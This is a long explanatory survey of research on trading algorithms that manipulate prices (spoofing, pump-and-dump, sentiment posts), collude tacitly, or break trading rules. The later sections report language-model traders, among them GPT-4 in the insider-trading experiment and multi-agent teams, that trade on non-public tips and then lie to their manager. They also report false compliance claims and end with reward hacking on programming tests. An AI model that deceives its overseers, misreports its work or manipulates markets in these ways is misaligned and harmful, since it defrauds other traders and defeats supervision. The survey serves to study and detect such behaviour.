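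Fees and spreads do not fully solve the problem. If trading costs one cent a share each way, the profit falls only to $43. One share rarely moves the price by a whole cent, so suppose all impacts are a hundredth as large. The 100-share round trip then makes 45 cents before costs and loses $1.55 after them. But a 1,000-share round trip makes about $48 before costs and $28 after them, because profit before costs grows roughly with the square of the number of shares, while costs grow in proportion to it.

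Fading impact is a better protection. If 90% of each purchase's effect in the original example disappears before the next trade, the price reaches only $100.10 before the block sale, and the round trip loses 45 cents even without fees. If all of the effect disappears, the loss is $5.50. Rival traders can provide the same protection. If another trader sells one share after each purchase, the price never rises more than a cent above $100.00, and the manipulator again loses $5.50.

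Other traders may also recognise that the small purchases belong together. If they respond to 100 single-share purchases as they would to one growing order, the price rises by ten cents in total rather than a dollar. The trader then pays about $100.067 a share on average and sells at $100.05, for a total loss of $1.66. This case fits the square-root rule better, because in practice the rule usually describes the impact of a whole order rather than of each small piece.

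Gatheral (2008), in *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, worked out how quickly impact must fade to make manipulation unprofitable. In this model the price at time t is

S(t) = S(0) + ∫ f(v(s)) · G(t − s) ds + noise

where v(s) is how fast the trader was buying or selling at an earlier time s, f is the immediate effect on the price, and G is the share of that effect that remains after the time t − s. The integral adds up what is left of every earlier trade. If G shrinks exponentially, then only an f proportional to trading speed rules out manipulation. With a square-root f, for instance, a trader can profit on average by buying slowly and selling five times as fast, much as in the $45 example.

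Impact that fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly is safer. If f grows as speed to the power δ, and G shrinks as time to the power −λ, then δ and λ must add up to at least 1 to prevent this type of manipulation. Gatheral cites estimates of about 0.6 for δ and 0.4 for λ, which puts real markets right at the limit. Gatheral left out the spread and other trading frictions, which give some extra protection. But *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) notes that later researchers found manipulation could still be possible even when δ and λ add up to at least 1.

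A learning algorithm that finds a curved relationship between order size and price has not necessarily found a profitable strategy. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) describes a market in which the price responds in proportion to the difference between buying and selling, while other traders place orders that counter the change. Large orders then move the price less than proportionally, yet no round trip makes money on average under the model's measure of cost.

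### Can a learner find the round trip?

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, simulated a market in which price manipulation is possible and compared ways of finding it. Permanent impact grew as trade size to the power 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moved the price only 26% further. Each episode had 21 steps, and the trader had to begin and end with no shares. A neural network took the time, the trader's holdings and the price as inputs and output how much to trade. After 500 episodes, the algorithm had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last one.

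The main competitor was a program that was given the correct equation for prices but had to estimate its parameters from earlier trades. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested both on 1,000 new simulations at three levels of volatility, the size of random price changes. They also included a benchmark that was given the equation and its parameters.

| Average profit (units of 0.0001) | Low volatility (0.002) | Medium (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
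|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11, not significant |
| Known equation, estimated from 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Known equation, estimated from 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Known equation and parameters | 23 | 25, not significant | 48, not significant |

With the same small amount of data, the learner made money while the program that estimated the equation lost heavily. That program's estimates were often far off. At medium volatility, for example, it estimated an impact exponent of 0.79 from 500 orders, when the true value was 0.1. The learner did not have to estimate an equation. With ten times as much data and low volatility, the estimating program did better. At the highest volatility, no profit was distinguishable from luck. That level is the most realistic of the three, because Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated it from Microsoft's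 share price in April 2018.

Even in the successful runs, the learner had less to discover than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines the learner's reward so that the value of shares bought counts as a gain, although a trader who buys is spending money. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign, the learner sold first instead. In this symmetrical market, selling slowly and buying back in one block is just as profitable, so both versions manipulated the price. But in each case the reward directly favoured the opening trades and the rules forced the closing one. The impact exponent of 0.1 also made the opportunity much larger than it would be at 0.6, the value Gatheral cites.

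### What the simulated markets leave out

Byrd's order-book traders do not learn. In the 1,500-share experiment, the nine slower ones kept trading the same way even though each lost over half a million dollars a day on average. A real firm would stop its program or teach it to ignore large bids that keep disappearing. The learner also had an unusual speed advantage, since its messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, compared with 21 to 399 microseconds for the order-book traders. A slower learner would more often have its fake bids filled before it could cancel them, and might learn that honest trading was more profitable.

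Other simulators make spoofing easy in different ways. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues) simulated a market with 24 ordinary traders, one market maker and one spoofer. Half of the ordinary traders learned from recent orders. Each ordinary trader's order was for one unit, while the fake bid was for 200, which would be hard to miss in a real market. The researchers supplied the fake bid, and reinforcement learning chose only the spoofer's selling price. Even so, spoofing was far less profitable when the market maker kept plenty of orders close to the fair price. In the most liquid markets, the spoofer lowered its profit target and traded more like the other traders.

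Real traders may also be more selective about which orders they respond to. In Byrd's market, it made no difference whether the hand-written spoofer placed its bids three or eight price steps from the best bid. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses detailed data from crypto exchanges to predict price changes, with a model that accounts for both the size of a new order and its distance from the best price.

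However, there is good evidence that the basic mechanism works outside simulations. Cartea and colleagues cite a study of the Korea Exchange that used records identifying individual traders and found that spoofers made substantial extra profits. The spoofers tended to choose volatile shares in smaller companies. Such shares are usually less liquid, which fits what Gu and colleagues found.

A learning algorithm can discover spoofing only if other traders react to its visible orders, because otherwise fake bids are useless. It can therefore discover spoofing in a live market or in a simulator whose traders respond to it, but not by practising on a recording of past trades, where the other traders' actions are fixed. Firms have good reason to use responsive simulators, since a recording also doesn't show the price impact of honest orders. A firm that trains its program this way needs to check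 for spoofing before letting it trade real money.

Manipulation through real trades can also depend on how others react to prices. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies and selects strategies, discovered a pump and dump. The algorithm drove the price up, momentum traders bought because the price was rising, and the algorithm sold to them. *Optimal attacks* makes a related theoretical argument about traders who must follow price-based rules. A market can meet Huberman and Stanzl's condition and still be open to manipulation if a change in price forces somebody else to trade. For example, if a fund has to sell 10,000 shares whenever the price closes below $99, a manipulator can sell enough to push the price to $98.99 and then buy from the fund more cheaply. This works even if the fund's managers know what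 is happening, as long as they have to obey the rule.

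## How learning algorithms coordinate without communicating

The manipulators in the previous section acted alone. When several learning programs trade in the same market, each one's profit also depends on what the others do, and they may end up competing less than they could, to their mutual benefit, without any agreement or communication. Economists call this tacit collusion. People usually find it hard to keep up without talking to each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether Q-learning programs could do it in a simulated securities market where they could not see each other's orders.

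### What competitors and cartels earn

In each round of the simulation, traders buy and sell a contract that expires at the end of the round, such as an option on its last day. The market has four kinds of participant:

- Two informed speculators know exactly what the contract will pay. Each is a separate learning program.
- Noise traders place random orders that carry no information about value.
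- Long-term investors ignore news about the contract. They buy more of it the further its price falls below its usual value, and sell more the further the price rises above it.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, but not who placed them, and sets the price. It tries to avoid both large holdings and prices far from the true value.

The resulting price follows a simple rule:

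p = v̄ + λ · (x₁ + x₂ + u)

Here v̄ is the contract's usual value, x₁ and x₂ are the speculators' orders (negative if they sell), u is the noise traders' total order, and λ is the price impact of one contract. If the contract turns out to be worth v, a speculator who bought x contracts earns (v − p) · x.

Suppose the contract is usually worth $100 but will pay $112 this time, each contract bought raises the price by a cent, and the noise traders happen not to trade. If the two speculators each maximise their own profit for the round, they buy 400 contracts each. The price rises to $108, and each speculator makes $4 per contract, or $1,600. If they acted as a cartel, they would buy only 300 each. The price would then rise to $106, and each would make $6 per contract, or $1,800.

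Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where the learners' profit falls between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (π_C − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

π_C is the profit the learners actually make, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the cartel profit. A score of 0 means full competition and a score of 1 means a perfect cartel.

Each program had a table of 46,500 estimates, one for each of 15 possible orders in each of 3,100 situations. Each situation was a combination of the last round's price, the last contract's value and the current contract's value. Dou and colleagues ran every experiment 1,000 times and let each run continue until neither program had changed its preferred orders for a million rounds.

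When there were many long-term investors and very little noise, the average score was about 0.75. In the $112 example, that corresponds to the middle row of this table:

| | Each speculator buys | Price | Each speculator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition (Δ = 0) | 400 | $108 | $1,600 |
| Learning programs (Δ = 0.75) | 350 | $107 | $1,750 |
| Cartel (Δ = 1) | 300 | $106 | $1,800 |

A score of 0.75 represents a modest gain in profit, because even a perfect cartel of two earns only 12.5% more than two competitors. Dou and colleagues put the learners' extra profit at about 10%. In the simulation's units, each learner earned about 54 a round, while the formulas give about 49 for a competitor and 55 for a cartel member.

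The effect on prices is proportionally larger. Dou and colleagues found that greater collusion went with lower liquidity, less informative prices and more mispricing. In the example, the price ends up $5 from the true value instead of $4, which is 25% more mispricing. They define price informativeness as the variance of the speculators' total order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order, so a drop in the speculators' order from 400 to 350 contracts lowers it by 23%. They measure liquidity by how little the market maker's own holdings change when noise traders trade, and the model's pricing rule implies that liquidity falls by about 30%.

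### Punishing aggressive trading

A cartel member can always make more by cheating, at least for one round. If one speculator buys 450 contracts while the other buys the agreed 300, the price rises to $107.50. The cheater makes $2,025 instead of $1,800, and the other makes only $1,350. The cartel therefore lasts only if cheating lowers the cheater's later profits.

A price-trigger strategy can make cheating unprofitable. A trader using this strategy trades cautiously unless the last price went beyond a limit that depends on what the contract was worth, in which case the trader competes fully for a while. In the example, a cheat gains $225 at first. If both speculators then buy 400 contracts in each of the next two rounds, the cheat loses $200 a round compared with continued cooperation. With a discount factor of 0.95, those losses are worth about $370, which is more than the initial gain.

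People might reason their way to such an arrangement, but a Q-learning program has no model of its rival. Dou and colleagues explain how two programs get there anyway:

1. Early on, both programs place mostly random orders. Against a rival who buys anywhere from 300 to 400 contracts, the most profitable order is above 400, so both programs come to prefer aggressive trading in every situation.
2. As the random orders die out, both programs trade aggressively all the time. They make less money than before, and their estimates for aggressive trading gradually fall.
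3. After a moderate price move, the estimate for aggressive trading eventually drops below the estimate for cautious trading, which has hardly changed. Both programs then trade cautiously. This earns more and keeps the next price move moderate too, so they return to the same situation and the estimate for caution rises.
4. After a large price move, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate. Both programs therefore trade aggressively after any large move, which works as a punishment even though nobody designed it as one.

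Dou and colleagues checked this explanation by interfering with the trained programs. In one test, they added an unexpected order that moved the price against the speculators. When this order was 0.25% the size of a speculator's usual order, the programs did not react. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off similarly aggressive trading in the next round and a weaker reaction a round later. In another test, they forced one program to trade more aggressively for a single round. It made extra money at its rival's expense, but then both programs traded aggressively and both did worse.

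The most convincing test removed the last price from the information the programs received. Without it, they could no longer learn to punish each other, and the score fell to zero. The extra profit therefore depended on the programs reacting to past prices and was not just a result of general caution.

Noise makes this kind of collusion hard to sustain, because a random order can look like cheating. Price-trigger strategies dominated only while the standard deviation of the noise traders' order was below about 2.7 contracts, whereas a speculator typically trades around 100 contracts under the model's formulas. In a busy market, few traders would be that large relative to the random flow. The strategies also need plenty of long-term investors. Without them, the market maker pays more attention to what the orders reveal about value, so the speculators trade cautiously to hide what they know,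 and the price is then weak evidence of how either has traded.

Within these limits, better-informed programs colluded more. The programs' profits rose when Dou and colleagues let them use longer price histories or past order flow. Collusion was also stronger when the programs gave more weight to future profits (a higher discount factor) and weaker when there were more speculators.

### When bad luck makes learners too cautious

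The programs also made unusually high profits in very noisy markets, where they did not react to past prices. With a noise level of 100 contracts, each program again earned about 54 a round. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively, it made more money and its rival did not respond. The programs had wrongly learned that aggressive trading was less profitable, so they held back even though nothing was deterring them.

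Suppose buying aggressively earns $10 a round on average, buying cautiously earns $8, and a program has estimated both correctly. Its learning rate is 0.1, and for simplicity it counts only immediate profit. In one round, the noise traders happen to buy as well, which pushes the price up, and the aggressive order loses $30. The new estimate for buying aggressively is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−30), or $6. This is below $8, so the program switches to buying cautiously. Once it has stopped exploring, it no longer tries buying aggressively, so the $6 estimate is never corrected.

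Good luck does not have the same lasting effect. If the noise traders had sold instead and the order had made $50, the estimate would have risen to $14. The program would have kept buying aggressively, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards $10. Dou and colleagues call this bias "over-pruning", because the program abandons aggressive strategies too early. Noise changes the profit on large orders more than on small ones, so large orders are the most likely to be abandoned after bad luck.

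If only one program made this mistake, its rival would benefit, but when both make it, the price moves less against them and both earn more than they would by competing. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and they call the price-trigger version collusion through "artificial intelligence". According to Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, the researchers had expected the price-trigger version but were surprised that collusion also arose in very noisy markets.

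More noise makes the learning bias worse, so the score rises again at high noise levels after falling at moderate ones. Goldstein later described the outcome as collusive at low and high noise levels but not at moderate ones. A lower learning rate reduces the bias. In the example above, a rate of 0.01 would have lowered the estimate only to $9.60 after the $30 loss, and the program would have kept buying aggressively.

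Who loses money to the programs depends on the market:

| Market | Each program's profit | Long-term investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many long-term investors, little noise | 54 | −108 | About 0 |
| Many long-term investors, much noise | 54 | −88 | −20 |
| Many long-term investors, extreme noise | 54.5 | +16 | −125 |
| Few long-term investors | 0.54 | About 0 | −1.08 |

Informed traders would cause most of these losses even if they competed. In the first row, the long-term investors lose 108 a round, and they would still lose about 98 if the informed traders competed, so collusion accounts for only about 10.

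Other simulations have found similar caution. Yang (2025), discussing *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, cites work by Colliard, Foucault and Lovo in which Q-learning market makers do not undercut each other's prices. If two of them offer a share at $100.04 and could still profit at $100.03, either could win all the customers by lowering its offer a cent, but they tend not to. Dou and colleagues note that these programs had no memory of past prices. Without it, they could not have punished each other for undercutting, which suggests that their high prices came from the way they learned. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong found spreads above the competitive level with market makers that used neural networks, so the problem is not limited to learners that use simple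 tables.

Caution can sometimes make a market more stable. In Yang's simulation, speculators could profit by attacking a currency if enough of them attacked together. Q-learning programs acting as the speculators attacked less often than theory predicts for rational traders, so they set off fewer crises.

### Building a bubble together

The programs described so far react to their current situation. In a second study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their speculators a planning module, which lets a program anticipate how its trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market in which a few informed speculators trade with momentum traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. The market also includes arbitrageurs, who can trade against mispricing only up to a point.

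The planning programs learned to push prices past their true value and then profit from the momentum traders who followed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that every 100 shares bought or sold moves the price by a cent:

1. Good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $102, and two speculators learn of it first. Each buys 15,000 shares, at an average price of $101.50. The price rises to $103, a dollar more than the share is worth.
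2. Momentum traders see the rise and buy 20,000 shares, which takes the price to $105.
3. Both speculators sell all their shares at the same time, at an average of $103.50. The price falls to $102.

The speculators make $60,000 between them. If they had bought until the price reached $102 and kept the shares, they would have made $20,000. The momentum traders paid an average of $104 for shares that are now worth $102, so they lose $40,000. The share's value rose by $2, but its price rose by $5 and then fell by $3.

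The profit depends on the momentum traders. Without them, the speculators would start selling at $103 rather than $105 and get back an average of $101.50 a share, the same as they paid. They would also break even if arbitrageurs sold 20,000 shares while the momentum traders were buying. This is why the limits on arbitrage matter, and why the programs settled on these strategies when momentum trading was strong, as Dou reports. The programs can also do the reverse, selling a share below its value and buying it back after momentum traders have sold.

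According to Goldstein, neither competing speculators nor ordinary Q-learners produced this price path. In slides, Goldstein (2026) describes the fall at the end as a "crash-like reversal". Goldstein reports that the path makes prices more volatile and fragile, but gives no figure for how much. The study is therefore better evidence that planning programs can learn to create bubbles than of how large those bubbles would be.

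Coordinating on a bubble is harder than trading cautiously. Dou identifies two obstacles. First, each speculator wants to sell before the other once the bubble is large. In the example, if one speculator sells all its shares at $105 before its rival has sold any, it makes $41,250 and its rival makes $18,750, instead of $30,000 each. If both expect this, they may sell before the momentum traders have bought much, and the bubble never grows. Second, a speculator that fails to join in at the start is hard to punish, because without a large bubble there is little profit to take away.

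The programs overcame these obstacles with what Dou calls "compounded" price-trigger rules. Goldstein says that these rules resemble the price triggers in the first study but require the speculators to coordinate on a whole sequence of trades, not just on how much to buy each round. As in the first study, the programs coordinated without communicating.

Mizuta's earlier experiment showed that a single program could discover a pump and dump. The new result suggests that competition between manipulators may not prevent such a scheme. A rival that recognises the bubble early could sell into it and keep it small, but a rival that is also a planning program may learn that waiting is more profitable. Both results depend on momentum traders who keep buying. Those who lose money might stop following rising prices, though others could take their place.

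### Is this just how markets work?

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this collusion. Brown counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in the first study's 44 pages, and points out that collusion ordinarily means a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. According to the study's abstract, the programs had no "agreement, communication, or intent".

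Dou and colleagues define collusion by traders' behavior, regardless of intent. Under their definition, traders collude if they earn more than they would by competing and if each could make a short-term gain by deviating at the others' expense. This definition is reasonable for studying market outcomes, but readers could easily take "collusion" to mean more than that.

Brown's title also suggests that the behaviour is normal, and some of it is. In the $112 example, even competing speculators stop buying when the price reaches $108, because they would make nothing if they drove it to $112. An informed trader's holding back is therefore not evidence of collusion. The programs in the first study held back further, buying 350 contracts where competitors would buy 400. When there was little noise, they did this only if they could see the last price, and they traded aggressively after large price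 moves. Ordinary caution about price impact does not explain either fact.

Brown's objection is stronger for noisy markets, where the programs don't respond to each other at all and each is simply making a mistake. A 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues showed Q-learning programs keeping product prices high by punishing price cuts. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that what happens in noisy markets might not count as collusion in that sense, but they argue that the consequences for other traders are largely the same. If so, regulators may be wrong to look only for punishments. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) reports that even simple pricing algorithms that make no threats settle on high prices. Whether the law can treat such an outcome as an offence is a separate question.

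According to Oninvest's *Collusion of robots*, Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine gives a different reason not to be too alarmed. He points to an old paradox that if prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather more of it. Informed traders need to make some profit, so slightly less informative prices might be worth having if the profits fund more research. We can't learn from the first study how much profit is needed, because its speculators learn each contract's value for free.

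### Would it happen in a real market?

Yang asks whether real firms would train their programs for as long as the simulations did. The simulated programs took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, depending on the settings. At one round every ten seconds of the trading day, 20 million rounds would take about 34 years. Even that pace is optimistic, because a round ends only when the contract expires and traders learn what it was worth. Market conditions would also change many times during training, so what the programs had learned might no longer apply.

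Dou and colleagues respond that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, where millions of rounds can be run quickly. This solves the problem of time but creates another, because the two programs in the study learned together, each adapting to the other. Two real firms would train their programs separately, against whatever rivals their own simulators contained. One program might learn to treat a 2% price move as cheating and the other a 5% move, and they could punish each other for trades that neither would consider aggressive.

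Newer algorithms may need much less training to collude. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two firms that set product prices with a more modern form of reinforcement learning. The firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is about a month of trading days at one round every ten seconds. In 36% of runs, they learned to punish a one-round price cut severely enough to make it unprofitable, but in the rest a firm could still have gained by cheating. Demand in the simulation was completely predictable, so the firms never had to tell a rival's price cut from random noise.

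A rival with a better algorithm could break up some kinds of collusion, especially collusion through over-pruning, because a firm that learned more accurately would discover that aggressive trading is profitable. In a March 2025 version of the first study, Dou and colleagues tested this by letting the programs choose their own learning rates. The programs tended to settle on cruder learning, even though either could have made more money by switching alone to a more accurate setting. Dou and colleagues suggest that if one trader upgrades, the others have to follow, and everyone's profits shrink.

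This is probably the least realistic part of the study. Trading firms employ people to find better algorithms, and a firm that can raise its profits this year is unlikely to hold back just because its rivals might catch up later. Better algorithms would reduce over-pruning, but they would not necessarily make markets competitive, because programs with more memory also got better at price-trigger collusion.

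Collusion also attracts new competitors. Suppose a third informed speculator enters the $112 market. If the first two each buy 400 contracts, the newcomer does best by buying 200, and makes $400. If they are colluding and buy only 350 each, the newcomer can buy 250 and make $625. The price rises to $109.50, and the profit of each original speculator falls from $1,750 to $875. They might learn to collude with the newcomer too, but Dou and colleagues found that collusion weakened as the number of speculators grew. Newcomers can limit collusion this way only if they can get the same information. If just two or three firms can afford the data and staff to predict a contract's value, their extra profits could last a long time.

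The programs in the first study all used the same algorithm with the same settings. In the March version, Dou and colleagues say that such similarity helps the programs collude but isn't strictly necessary, and that real firms may resemble each other because they build on similar models. Aldridge explains that a market can produce good prices even when individual traders make mistakes, as long as the mistakes are independent and tend to cancel out. If most programs over-prune, they are too cautious in the same way, and their mistakes don't cancel out.

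Goldstein's point that programs do not know they are in an experiment holds for these studies, since the programs would react the same way to the same numbers from a real exchange. But the experiments also show that the programs' behaviour depends strongly on the market. Changing the amount of noise can replace price-trigger collusion with over-pruning, or remove most of the extra profit. Reducing the number of long-term investors eliminates price triggers. Predicting what would happen in a real market would therefore require knowing how noisy it is, how many informed traders it has and which algorithms they use. Experiments with human subjects have the same difficulty.

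Goldstein and Yang also draw different lessons for policy. Goldstein thinks regulators may need a new approach, because they have traditionally required evidence of communication or intent before acting against collusion. Yang finds it reassuring that the programs behaved much as economic theory predicts, since this means policies based on the theory should remain largely valid. The two views are partly compatible, because theory can help identify the markets where collusion is most likely, even if the usual evidence of an agreement will be missing there.

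The first study suggests that if informed traders are using price triggers, they should all trade more aggressively for a round or two after an unusually large price move. The increase should be about the same however large the move was. An exchange with records of who placed each order could check for this pattern. Over-pruning would be much harder to detect because it involves no punishments. An investigator would have to establish what several firms knew and then show that they were trading too little on it.

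## Language-model traders that break rules and conceal it

The Q-learning programs that discovered spoofing had no information about market rules. A language model is trained on text that includes laws, court cases and news reports, so it can usually describe insider trading or manipulation before it places its first order. Whether it breaks the rules depends more on its instructions, the pressure it is under and how closely anyone checks its work than on this knowledge.

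A language-model agent writes the explanation that its supervisor reads, so it can also lie about what it did. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) mentions an order-placing model that learned to disguise spoofing as market making, but it could do so only through its orders.

### The insider-trading experiment

The best-known experiment on this is by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, who in 2023 put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of a simulated portfolio. It worked roughly as follows:

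1. GPT-4 played Alpha, an AI trader under pressure to perform at a fictional firm.
2. It received a tip that was not public. Company policy forbade trading on such information.
3. It chose whether to make the trade.
4. If it did, its manager asked it to account for the decision.

GPT-4 traded on the tip and then hid this from the manager, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that GPT-4's likelihood of making the trade changed substantially depending on whether its instructions encouraged profit or strongly discouraged insider trading, even though the opportunity and the pressure stayed the same.

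Researchers dispute how much this shows about deliberate deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the prompt in effect tells the model to play a character with an elaborate background, so the model may just be continuing a story. Someone who sells shares to Alpha the day before a merger loses the same amount either way. But the distinction matters for predicting what other agents will do, because one with a plainer prompt might behave differently.

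Shkolnikov adds that a model can give a false report without aiming to mislead. If one coin toss decides whether to trade on a tip and another decides whether to admit it, a quarter of runs will look like a cover-up. A better test is whether the model lies more when the lie could work. Shkolnikov rebuilt the scenario with two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each favoured concealment before it answered. In some runs, Shkolnikov stated in the prompt that the manager, Amy, already knew about the tip.

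When Amy did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen, so the models were sensitive to whether they could mislead her. But the effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov phrased the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive phrasing, and only 8 and 1 with negative phrasing.

Shkolnikov also compared a prompt that gave the model a motive to hide the tip with one that gave the same motive and told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. This suggests that, with these two models, a dishonest user may be a bigger danger than a model that invents its own fraud.

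### Teams of agents

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Collude*, tested whether dividing the work among several agents changes the result. In their teams, one agent gathered information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager. They tried seven models under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, and five kinds of pressure. They ran each combination 100 times with single agents and 100 times with teams, for 14,000 runs of each.

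| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in its report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it under direct questioning, if it had hidden it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| All three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

The teams deceived the manager twice as often as single agents did, almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. An agent that had done so nearly always hid it, whether it worked alone or in a team. In one run, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that it would "need to formulate a deceptive response", then told Amy that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company.

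Pressure and teamwork reinforced each other. When the prompt described a threat to the firm's survival, single agents traded on the tip in 41.5% of runs and teams in 95.6%. Ethical instructions did little to restrain teams facing this threat. The teams still kept up the deception to the end in 80% of runs, 71 percentage points more than single agents with the same instructions.

Some of this difference may come from the job descriptions rather than from teamwork. The first agent's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the second agent received the tip as part of a colleague's normal work. A team with one agent assigned to check for inside information might do better than a single agent.

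Training can reduce the problem. Onyame and colleagues trained the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading, and the share of team runs with sustained deception fell from 62% to 30%. In a second stage, each model wrote its own answers while a smaller, honesty-trained model supplied the words it would have preferred at every step, and the share fell to 15%. But when the risk of getting caught was high, teams of the smallest Llama model traded on the tip slightly more often after the second stage than before it (20% of runs, up from 15%).

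All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025. Another language model judged which reports were deceptive. Neither Onyame and colleagues nor Shkolnikov tested a leading closed model such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude. Their rates are therefore a poor guide to the behavior of the agents that Robinhood's customers use, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Current models under trading rules

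Two other studies tested current closed models on trading tasks without an insider tip. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave each model $100,000 and three decisions a day for ten days, under rules such as a daily price limit or a ban on reselling shares bought the same day. Software checked every order and rejected any that broke a rule.

| | Orders that broke a market rule | Rejected orders, aggressive persona | Rejected orders, conservative persona |
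|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.0% | 14.6% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.8% | 28.8% | 9.0% |

The last two columns also include orders that failed for other reasons, such as a lack of cash. Astra's figures are low partly because it placed no orders in 42.5% of sessions. All three models had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit, but telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect.

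Most of this looks like carelessness. An order above the price limit cheats nobody, because the exchange rejects it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band", but tried to sell 900 shares at that price anyway and wrote that the order complied with all the rules. If the model had been trying to hide the breach, it would probably not have described it in the same answer. The false assurance could still mislead a supervisor who reads only the last line, and AI supervisors can be misled too. When Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to audit rejected orders, it approved more of them when it was also given the trader's explanation. Explicitly telling it to check the orders against the rules reduced the error.

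*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for manipulation by giving Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 lawful jobs in a simulated order book, either buying 40 lots cheaply or acting as a market maker. The study's detectors found no spoofing patterns in 1,680 sessions, even though large visible orders moved the price in many of them and spoofing could have been profitable. The only alerts came when a model traded with its own earlier quote. When nothing blocked such trades, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions, and in 2 of 30 after a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Traders sometimes buy from themselves deliberately to fake activity, but a model can do it by accident if it fails to account for its old quote.

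Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design spoofing schedules that would escape detection, and it refused all 240 times. They used only one prompt, which described the surveillance rules and asked for a way around them, so a less explicit request might have succeeded.

By contrast, the learner in Byrd's earlier spoofing experiment began placing fake bids within ten simulated days. Haiku and Sonnet did not adjust their behavior between sessions based on profit, so an accidental success could not become a habit. A firm that further trained a language model on the model's trading profits would remove this protection.

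### Manipulating prices with social media posts

A reinforcement learner can also use a language model as a tool. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a learner two controls. One set how many shares to buy or sell, and the other set the mood of a social media post about the stock, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small Llama model then wrote the post, drawing on recent orders and any information it had about the company.

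A second trader read a sample of posts about once a minute. It classified each as positive, neutral or negative and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both this trader and the learner traded against replayed Nasdaq orders for eight shares and one fund. The only objective Byrd gave the learner was to maximise its reward, the percentage change in its portfolio's value.

The learner worked out which moods led the other trader to trade in its favour. One upbeat post predicted a "MAJOR MOONSHOT" for Apple. Another accused unnamed traders of a pump and dump and cited a sale of 10,000 shares that never happened.

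In the simulation, the learner's average profit was about $803 per trading day, 50% more than the roughly $533 made by a version that could not post. The average loss of its intended victim, the other trader, grew by less than $3, from about $17 to $20. Almost all of the learner's extra profit of around $270 therefore came at the expense of the replayed orders, which could not react to the new prices.

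The size of the gain is uncertain. Daily profits in most of the stocks varied by $1,500 or more around their average, and Byrd ran only 20 trials per stock, so luck could explain part of the difference. Byrd also measured the gain on the same hour of trading that the learner had practised on. When it traded without posts, the learner averaged over $500 in that hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour. The experiment is better evidence that a learner can discover this kind of manipulation than of how much it would earn.

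The arrangement also bypasses the language model's knowledge of the rules. The prompt is for an opinionated post about a stock, a harmless request by itself, and doesn't mention the learner's holdings. The learner has no information about what a post is. Because no request mentions manipulation, a refusal like Sonnet's is unlikely, and liability is harder to assign. Outsiders can use the same channel against trading agents by planting false news for them to read.

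### Cheating on other tasks

There is much more evidence about cheating on other kinds of work, especially programming. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct answer could pass. Vaid instructed the agents not to use special tricks to pass the test and to report the problem instead.

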